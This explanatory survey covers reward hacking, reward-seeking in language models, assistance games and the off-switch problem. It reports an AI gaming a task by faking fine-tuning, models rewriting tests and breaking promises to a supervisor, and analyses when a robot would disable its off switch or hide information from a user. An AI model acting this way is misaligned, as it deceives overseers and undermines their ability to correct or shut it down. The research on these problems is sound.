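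Either raising the score of the better evening or lowering the score of the worse one would fit such a comparison. The method is biased towards lowering scores, because most known cases of hacking involve a reward that is too high for some bad behaviour. It also avoids changing the reward where the proxy already matches the person's preferences. On simulators like those Laidlaw and colleagues used, it did well with far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a simulated person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the results are weak evidence about real raters with other habits.

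Liu and colleagues use Laidlaw's definition unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe reward hacking informally and set a higher standard for proxies. They call a proxy misspecified if optimizing it gives anything less than the best possible policy. Even the proxy for attic and bedroom is misspecified by that standard, since a robot that follows it may leave the kitchen dirty.

### Cheating on a task

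For language models, "reward hacking" often refers to behavior that doesn't require a reward function. In one test, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy the original model and add random noise to the copy's weights, to make it look as if training had taken place.

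The blog post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two meanings of the term. Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training, when a model learns behaviour that its reward function favours but its developers didn't want. Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task described to it, for example by rewriting the tests its code has to pass.

Reward exploitation and task gaming often occur together, because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. But a chatbot that learns flattery from a reward model exploits its reward without cheating on any task. Researchers have also produced task gaming without a faulty reward, by training models on documents about reward hacking and even by training with perfectly correct labels. Someone who sees only the cheating can't tell whether a faulty reward caused it, and if something else did, repairing the reward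 may not stop the cheating.

The post recommends reserving "reward hacking" for exploiting a training reward, which is closer to the academic definitions. Those definitions could also apply to a coding task if its tests are treated as a proxy. However, the bound from *Correlated Proxies* compares a policy with a base policy on a known proxy, and an outside tester who catches a model cheating usually has neither the base policy nor the proxy.

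Some evaluators measure how often models game tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses an automated monitor to search records of the model's reasoning and actions for cheating. Because the monitor may miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

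Terminology for reward hacking was already inconsistent, and language models made it more so. The conference version of the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although its abstract still defines "reward hacking". A survey from Fudan University, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), lists five synonyms or near-synonyms for reward hacking. One of them, goal misgeneralization, is a different problem, since it can arise when the reward is correct. The survey also credits Skalse and colleagues with the idea that hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy lowers true performance. However, their formal definition requires only that the proxy and true rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

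### Models that aim at the grader

A model might also do what its developers want only because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test or a monitor during ordinary use.

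As long as the grader and the developers want the same thing, nobody can detect this from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are the other way round.
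2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish the task without it.

The models came from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The experiments also included a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat by editing tests. On a harmless question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b.

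This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), the blogger vigji reported not finding the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may depend on the training run, or the documents may not have changed Olmo's beliefs properly. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method took a lot of adjustment and that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

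Reward-seeking differs from both academic definitions of reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues cite the 2022 paper but explicitly exclude cases like the spinning boat, because the boat had no notion of a grader. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they add that a model can show either reward hacking or reward-seeking without the other. A model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests as skipped, and a reward-seeker with an accurate grader may behave well. Skalse and Laidlaw judge a policy by the rewards it collects, so they always classify two models with identical behaviour the same way. The belief experiment can distinguish such models because it tests how each would act if its beliefs were different.

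Redwood Research prefers the broader term "fitness-seeking". Its essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term for a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training and evaluations.

### How training spreads a trait

Recent work on training dynamics asks why reward-seeking, or any other trait, becomes more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

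$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the amount of the trait in an output and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and 60% of the polite answers are correct but only 40% of the others. If training keeps only correct answers, the polite share rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded politeness. In a small simulation, a trait with no influence on the reward rose or fell in this way, depending on whether it was positively or negatively correlated with what the reward did measure.

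Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible because thinking about the grader helps in every environment, while a trick for one kind of test helps only on that kind of test.

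This research studies traits and doesn't need a definition of reward hacking, but its mathematics is close to Laidlaw's definition. If the trait is the true reward, the Price equation implies that the true reward rises while it is positively correlated with the proxy under the current policy. Laidlaw's definition requires that correlation only under the base policy. In the traffic simulator, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes among cars that drive roughly as people do, so optimizing speed should help at first. Optimizing speed becomes harmful once the cars learn to block the ramps, because the fastest traffic then has the longest waits.

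## Assistance games and whether they can be solved

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and RLHF usually learn a reward from people first and then optimize it. An assistance game combines these stages, so the assistant learns what a person wants while helping her. For years researchers could solve only very small games, and some who had worked on them decided that the framework didn't suit modern AI. Since 2025, researchers at Berkeley have made both practical and theoretical progress.

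### One reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is a Markov decision process with two players, a human ($H$) and a robot ($R$):

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Each player has a set of actions, and the next state depends on what both of them do. $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals, and the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on which goal $\theta$ is the true one. At the start, chance picks a state and a goal with the probabilities in $P_0$. Both players know these probabilities, but only the human sees the goal. From then on both players act, see each other's actions and collect the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total:

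$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

No rule tells the human to teach or the robot to ask questions. They do these things when it raises the shared reward.

An example from the 2016 paper shows how this differs from learning a reward first. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

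Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that uses IRL concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5 and acts on the average of those values, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In general, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although if she ignored the robot she would do so only at exactly 0.5.

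If a human acts as if she were alone, the robot's best response is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But when the robot uses IRL, she can do better by choosing actions that teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared these two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. The human who acted as if alone went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The human who chose her route to teach visited several good spots, and the robot then did significantly better, as measured by her true reward.

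The robot in an assistance game also never has to settle on one reward. It can act on the information it has while remaining uncertain about the rest. The argument that such a robot would let people switch it off is based on this ability.

### Planning with a hidden goal

To build an assistant, designers usually start by fixing a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each human action given the state and the human's goal. The human can then be treated as part of the environment, and the assistant's task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision maker can't see part of the state, in this case the human's goal.

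Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant needs a good action for every belief it might hold in every state. If a resident either cares about the rug or doesn't, the assistant's belief is a single probability, and rounding it to the nearest 10% leaves 11 possible beliefs. With 20 possible goals and the same rounding, there are about 20 million. Each action also affects what the assistant will know later, so it may be better to wait and see where the resident walks than to help immediately.

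Without a fixed model of the human, solving an assistance game means computing the human's and the assistant's policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this problem is also a POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. But each instruction to the human must specify an action for every goal she might have, so three possible actions and ten possible goals give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different instructions for a single step. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential factor in 2018 by using the fact that the human has full information. Even so, the games researchers solved before 2025 had fewer than 20 possible goals.

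Some assistance games are much easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identified a class in which the robot can be sure of the goal after a single human action. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives that a 20% probability.

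She puts her block at the side. Someone building the wide shape alone would always do that, and someone building the tall shape alone would do it half the time. A robot that uses IRL therefore raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. The tall shape still seems more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape, so she gets the wrong shape with either move.

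A robot can avoid this by assuming that she chooses her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the tall shape would place the top block herself, because even a robot that takes her moves literally could then identify the shape. A block at the side must therefore mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning gives optimal play if every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without any loss. But a person who wants the tall shape and starts at the side without thinking will now get the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac accept that people may not be trying to send signals, but argue that the robot still gives them more control over the result.

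### The case for giving up

In 2026, Lawrence Chan reviewed his work on the assistive bandit, an assistance game in which the human is still learning her own tastes. This made it harder than the usual assistance game. The robot needed beliefs about the human's beliefs, such as how likely it was that she expected to dislike durian. Standard planning methods scaled very badly with such beliefs, so Chan used reinforcement learning to train a neural network with memory.

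Chan thought assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and that they hadn't been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 the much cruder RLHF had become the standard method. Chan believes people largely abandoned the study of reward-learning formalisms for good reason. He also said that nobody in AI safety had really built on his paper, though the Berkeley paper on people who are still learning has since extended its setting.

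Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, thinks assistance games are a great framework but doesn't work on them. If engineers built advanced AI out of explicit planning or search, they could write uncertainty about human goals directly into it. In deep learning, training instead searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program it finds. To get the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to be unsure what people want and learn it by observing them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs would behave the same way on those inputs, and only some would reason as the theory requires. Shah argues that anyone who tries to make sure training finds the right kind ends up working on the same problems as other alignment researchers.

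This is a serious objection. It resembles partial identifiability in IRL, except that here behaviour fails to reveal how a network reasons.

In the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more basic complaint. He considered the robot's uncertainty a distraction, because designing a robot that ends up with the right goal is "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal". The robot still needs a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. One participant who likes CIRL agreed that nobody has such an account and added that the inference becomes impractical in large environments, but still regarded CIRL as a first step in a good direction.

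### An assistant that builds houses

The best reply so far to Chan's point about complicated settings is *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper from Berkeley. It introduces an assistance game based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The human and the assistant build a house together, but only the human sees the blueprint. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air, and there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The blueprints came from houses that people had built for an earlier project, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

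The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. PPO easily learned to build a house from a known blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, the rewards were too noisy to learn from, because they depended partly on what the human did and because even a sensible guess about the next block was sometimes wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and removing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

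The table shows average results with a simulated human on 1,000 test houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, so the setup was no longer an assistance game. The paper warns that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

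AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and how much it is worth. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so the network has to predict them. It reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

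1. The policy head suggests the assistant's next action.
2. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
3. The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
4. The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The search draws the human's next action from the fourth head and averages the reward over the possibilities in the third.

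The goal head also lets the assistant handle $10^{400}$ goals by storing ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations instead of one for every possible house. These are enough to calculate the expected reward because each block earns its point separately. They would not be enough for a goal whose parts are worth something only in combination, such as a computer program that has to pass a test. The number of goals therefore makes the game look somewhat harder than it is.

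### Choosing a human model

An assistant trained with a poor model of human behavior may be useless to real people. The researchers therefore compared eight human models, using 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the actions of people who built alone, and lower is better.

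| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-based, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The PPO model is roughly Boltzmann-rational, the usual assumption in reward learning. It built far faster than people do and predicted their actions worst. The imitation model predicted actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people. The piKL method searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitation model would do, and it matched people in both building speed and choice of actions. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models performed worst when the researchers paired them with the other human models, so the researchers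 used piKL for the final assistant.

This partly answers Ngo's complaint, since 18 sessions were enough to get a useful human model. But the model only had to capture how people build a house from a blueprint in front of them, not what they want from a house or whether they might change their minds.

### The test with real people

The researchers compared their assistant with one trained in the style of a language model. The latter first learned to predict a simulated human's actions in 10,000 games, without seeing the blueprints. The researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate the experienced player. When paired with the piKL human, it built 2.9% of the house and saved about 4 of the human's 245 actions. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26.0% and saved about 65.

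Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each of them built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with a human expert. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings for helpfulness were:

- 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant
- 3.1 for the AssistanceZero assistant
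- 4.0 for the human expert

People also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed others.

The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is probably too favourable to AssistanceZero, which could practise in simulation with access to the true score, while the fine-tuned assistant had only the nine sessions with the experienced player to imitate. The paper also presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but includes no full RLHF baseline. The authors explain that RLHF for language models compares single replies, and that a rater would find it hard to say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. This is a fair point about single actions, but early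 RLHF compared short clips of behaviour, and a version of that might have worked here. The study therefore shows that an assistance game can produce a helpful assistant, but not that this assistant is better than one trained with RLHF.

As for Chan's verdict, the game is far more complicated than anything researchers had solved before, but the model is a small network trained for that one game. Training used a ready-made collection of goals and an exact formula for scoring them, and neither exists for most of what people ask of an AI system. The paper does outline a version for language models.

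The results on Shah's objection are mixed. AssistanceZero has explicit uncertainty about the goal and an explicit search, much like the systems that Shah said would suit the theory. But when the researchers switched off the search after training and used the policy head alone, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house. The finished assistant can therefore work as an ordinary trained network whose reasoning nobody has examined. A version without memory was no help at all, so the assistant must be using what it has seen the person do. It may keep track of what the person might want, or it may have learned a large set of habits that work for houses like those in training.

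*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) reports that in earlier experiments by Woodward and colleagues, neural networks trained on an assistance game also learned to seek information and answer questions without being programmed to do so. This is consistent with Shah's argument, because his worry is how such networks would behave in situations unlike their training, which neither experiment tested.

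### A guarantee of 63%

Success in one game doesn't show that assistance games can be solved in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a simpler game, repeated over many rounds, can be solved. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then responds. Both receive the same reward. They start without an agreed meaning for the human's actions, so they have to work one out as they play.

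Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. Let $r_t$ be the reward that the players actually receive in round $t$, and $r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t)$ the reward they would have received from a fixed pair of policies. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The first term is a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for the best fixed pair, chosen with hindsight. The players have to match that pair's total when $\alpha = 1$, but only have to reach the fraction $\alpha$ of it when $\alpha$ is lower.

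Finding the best pair is hard even for someone who knows all the preferences. Suppose a person has six equally common moods and a remote control with two buttons, and a robot can bring one of three breakfast trays. Tray A suits moods 1 to 3, tray B suits moods 4 to 6, and tray C suits moods 2 to 5. The best plan uses one button for A and the other for B, which covers every mood. The obvious shortcut is to start with C, the tray that suits the most moods, and then add whichever tray helps most, but this covers only five moods.

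With three trays, anyone can check all the combinations, but with ten preferences and five actions for each player there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Choosing the trays is an example of the maximum coverage problem. Computer scientists have known since 1998 that doing better than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of the optimum, about 63%, is intractable in the worst case for this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used this result to prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve low assistance regret for any $\alpha$ above $1 - 1/e$, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that researchers believe to be intractable (formally, RP = NP).

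There are also efficient algorithms that reach this limit. The human's algorithm keeps a plan for both players, follows the human's half and rarely changes the plan. The assistant doesn't know the plan. For each human action, it keeps a separate record of which responses have worked lately. The players lose some reward after each change of plan while the assistant catches up, so the human needs to be consistent and the assistant needs to adapt quickly.

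Over time, the players' average reward reaches at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed bound on any remaining shortfall halves each time the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. If the players agree on a code before they start, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it. The 63% guarantee covers the worst case, and players will do better in many games. In the blocks game of Lazarski and Fisac, for example, each goal has its own free signal and perfect play is easy to compute. The breakfast problem is hard partly because two buttons can't distinguish six moods.

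People who can speak or type have far more signals than that, which should make their goals easier to convey. But the algorithms' running time and the bounds on regret both grow with the number of possible actions, and the number of possible messages is enormous. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do. It assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after each round, although the lack of a reliable true reward is the main reason for studying reward learning. Each round also allows only one exchange, so the assistant can't ask a question and wait for the answer, or gradually work out a single goal as the Minecraft assistant does.

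Preferences also must not depend on what the players do. With three preferences and two signals, an adversary who chooses each preference in response to the players' earlier play can make them lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they learn. No adversary chooses a real person's preferences, but an assistant may well influence them.

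Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented this work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference where *AssistanceZero* had appeared the year before. Chan's view that the formalism isn't fruitful now looks too pessimistic about theory, though his point about large models still holds. Shah's objection applies fully to a language model trained to play the same game, but not to the assistant in these proofs, because its designers wrote out every rule by which it learns.

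## Accepting shutdown and asking for help

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argued that a robot in an assistance game has a reason to let the human switch it off, because it doesn't know her goal and can learn something about it when she presses the switch. Later work found several exceptions.

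### The argument for leaving the switch alone

The robot has one action in mind. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off. The case for waiting has four premises:

1. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for the human.
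2. It is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her.
3. She knows, and she stops the action only if it is bad.
4. Waiting for her answer costs nothing.

Suppose the action is worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 points with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits, she allows the action only when it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for an action of unknown value $U$,

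$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could turn out well or badly. In the example, her knowledge is worth an extra 4 points to the robot.

This holds only if her decision depends on the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, whatever it was about to do, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. The robot should therefore protect itself from lightning but not from her. Earlier, in 2015, Soares and colleagues adjusted the robot's reward so that being switched off wouldn't reduce it. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

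### Human error and misplaced certainty

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth 6(1 − $e$) − 4$e$ = 6 − 10$e$ points. Acting is worth 2 points, so waiting is better only when $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, and the stakes are still 10 points, waiting is better only when $e$ is below 1 − $p$, the robot's estimate of the chance that acting alone would be a mistake.

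| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, if she errs 5% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong. If it is completely certain of the wrong goal, it has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes, and it will interpret an attempt to stop it as one of those mistakes.

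How often people err therefore matters a great deal. The original paper assumes a Boltzmann-rational human. With the noise parameter set to 1, she wrongly allows an action worth −1 point 27% of the time, but an action worth −10 only about once in 22,000 cases. This model probably underestimates errors when the stakes are high, since high-stakes decisions can also be hard. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game of incomplete information. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that that analysis unrealistically models an irrational human as minimizing her own utility.

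Benavoli and colleagues also tested how uncertainty affects deference in 1,000 simulations, in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred to the person when it kept only its single best estimate, but sometimes did when it kept even a rough measure of its uncertainty. Standard reward models also produce a single number, so a machine that simply maximized that number would have no reason to defer to a fallible person.

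Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use, especially with many possible actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend giving it as much uncertainty as the evidence justifies. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The fourth premise also matters, because in the example with an infallible human, the robot would stop asking if each question took away more than 4 points.

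### When each side knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job was written for 1.0 or 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

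| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, which gives an average of 1 point. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant should sometimes bypass the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they share a goal.

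Surprisingly, an assistant can end up consulting a user less often when the user is better informed. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B.

| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, which earns an average of 1 point. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B, which earns an average of 1.33, compared with 1.17 for always waiting. She can now tell 1.0 from 1.1, so it helps her to know that the code is type B. The assistant can't tell her this directly, but she can infer it if the assistant waits only with type B.

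Garber and colleagues also found that giving the assistant less information can make it defer less, and that allowing it to send one more kind of message can change the best plan from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, because she can then make every decision herself. In the first example, she would run only compatible code, for an average of 2 points.

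These exceptions leave the user better off by the game's own measure. Garber and colleagues argue that they can still be a concern, because a payoff function may not capture everything a person cares about. For instance, she might value staying in control. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice, and their game lasts only one round.

### Hiding information to help

A person needs to see what is going on to use an off switch well. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever hide things from her. They defined an action as observation-interfering if it gives her strictly less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They found three reasons for an assistant to take such actions.

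The first is to pass on what the assistant knows. A user lists the available versions of CUDA, the graphics-card software, but only the assistant knows which of them will work with her other programs. If it can't speak to her, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list. Each removal hides something, but a user who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can tell her what it knows, it doesn't need to remove anything. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by what a user who knows the assistant's whole policy can learn.

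An assistant may also hide facts to find out what the user wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers built around ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics cards. It could mislabel one of the two as a graphics machine and see which she picks. If she can state her preference, the assistant no longer has this reason to hide facts.

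The third reason is human error. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$ earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often chooses wrongly when she knows that only 1 point is at stake. The example is meant to represent long documents that confuse people, but the calculation depends on how close the options are in value, not on the manual's length.

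In a simulation with five products, hiding products never helped when the assistant had no private information, and hiding them helped more as its private information increased. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, in effect choosing for her.

Assistance games can also favour giving the user more information. Lang and colleagues showed that RLHF can teach an agent to hide error messages from a trusting rater, but in a similar assistance game described by Emmons and colleagues, the assistant should turn error logging back on. An installation succeeds half the time, and the user can then run an experiment worth 1 point if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she shouldn't run the experiment, so she gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and averages 0.5.

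### Ranking shutdown above every task

Benavoli and colleagues argue that machines need uncertainty but must also allow for incomplete preferences, meaning that a person may be unable to rank two options. Someone choosing between a flat near work and a larger one further away may weigh distance and space differently from day to day. If she is forced to choose, her answers will contradict each other, and a robot will mistake the contradictions for errors. A robot with no uncertainty would then never defer to her. They would let people answer that they can't compare two options, and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They criticize the usual RLHF practice of making raters pick a winner.

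Their other proposal concerns the shutdown command. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. He also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Giving a robot a finite bonus for following whatever shutdown instruction is in force wouldn't reliably solve this. With a bonus of 100 points and tasks worth 10 points each, a robot told to stop would obey if it had 9 tasks left but carry on if it had 11. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient plan would be worth infinity and the robot couldn't choose between them.

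Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares plans by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and compares their value for the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of small gains on the lower priority can outweigh the higher one.

This solves the problem in theory, but in a different way from the off-switch game. The robot obeys because obedience ranks first, not because it has learned that its plan was bad. It would also obey the toddler, so someone would have to ensure that the car can always stop safely. Absolute priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, since every trip carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier because the command is clear. They leave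 building the ranking into a real system for future work, and warn that the ranking would be hard to learn from preference data.

### When to call an expert

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the human wants. A robot may also need help because it lacks the knowledge to do something safely. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Benjamin Plaut and colleagues, defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Most learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm, so its algorithms can try everything and see what works. This approach is unsafe when some mistakes are irreparable. A machine that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe 100 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding one. Plaut and colleagues study when a machine can be formally guaranteed to avoid catastrophe, and argue that high-stakes systems need a designated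 supervisor whom they can ask for help.

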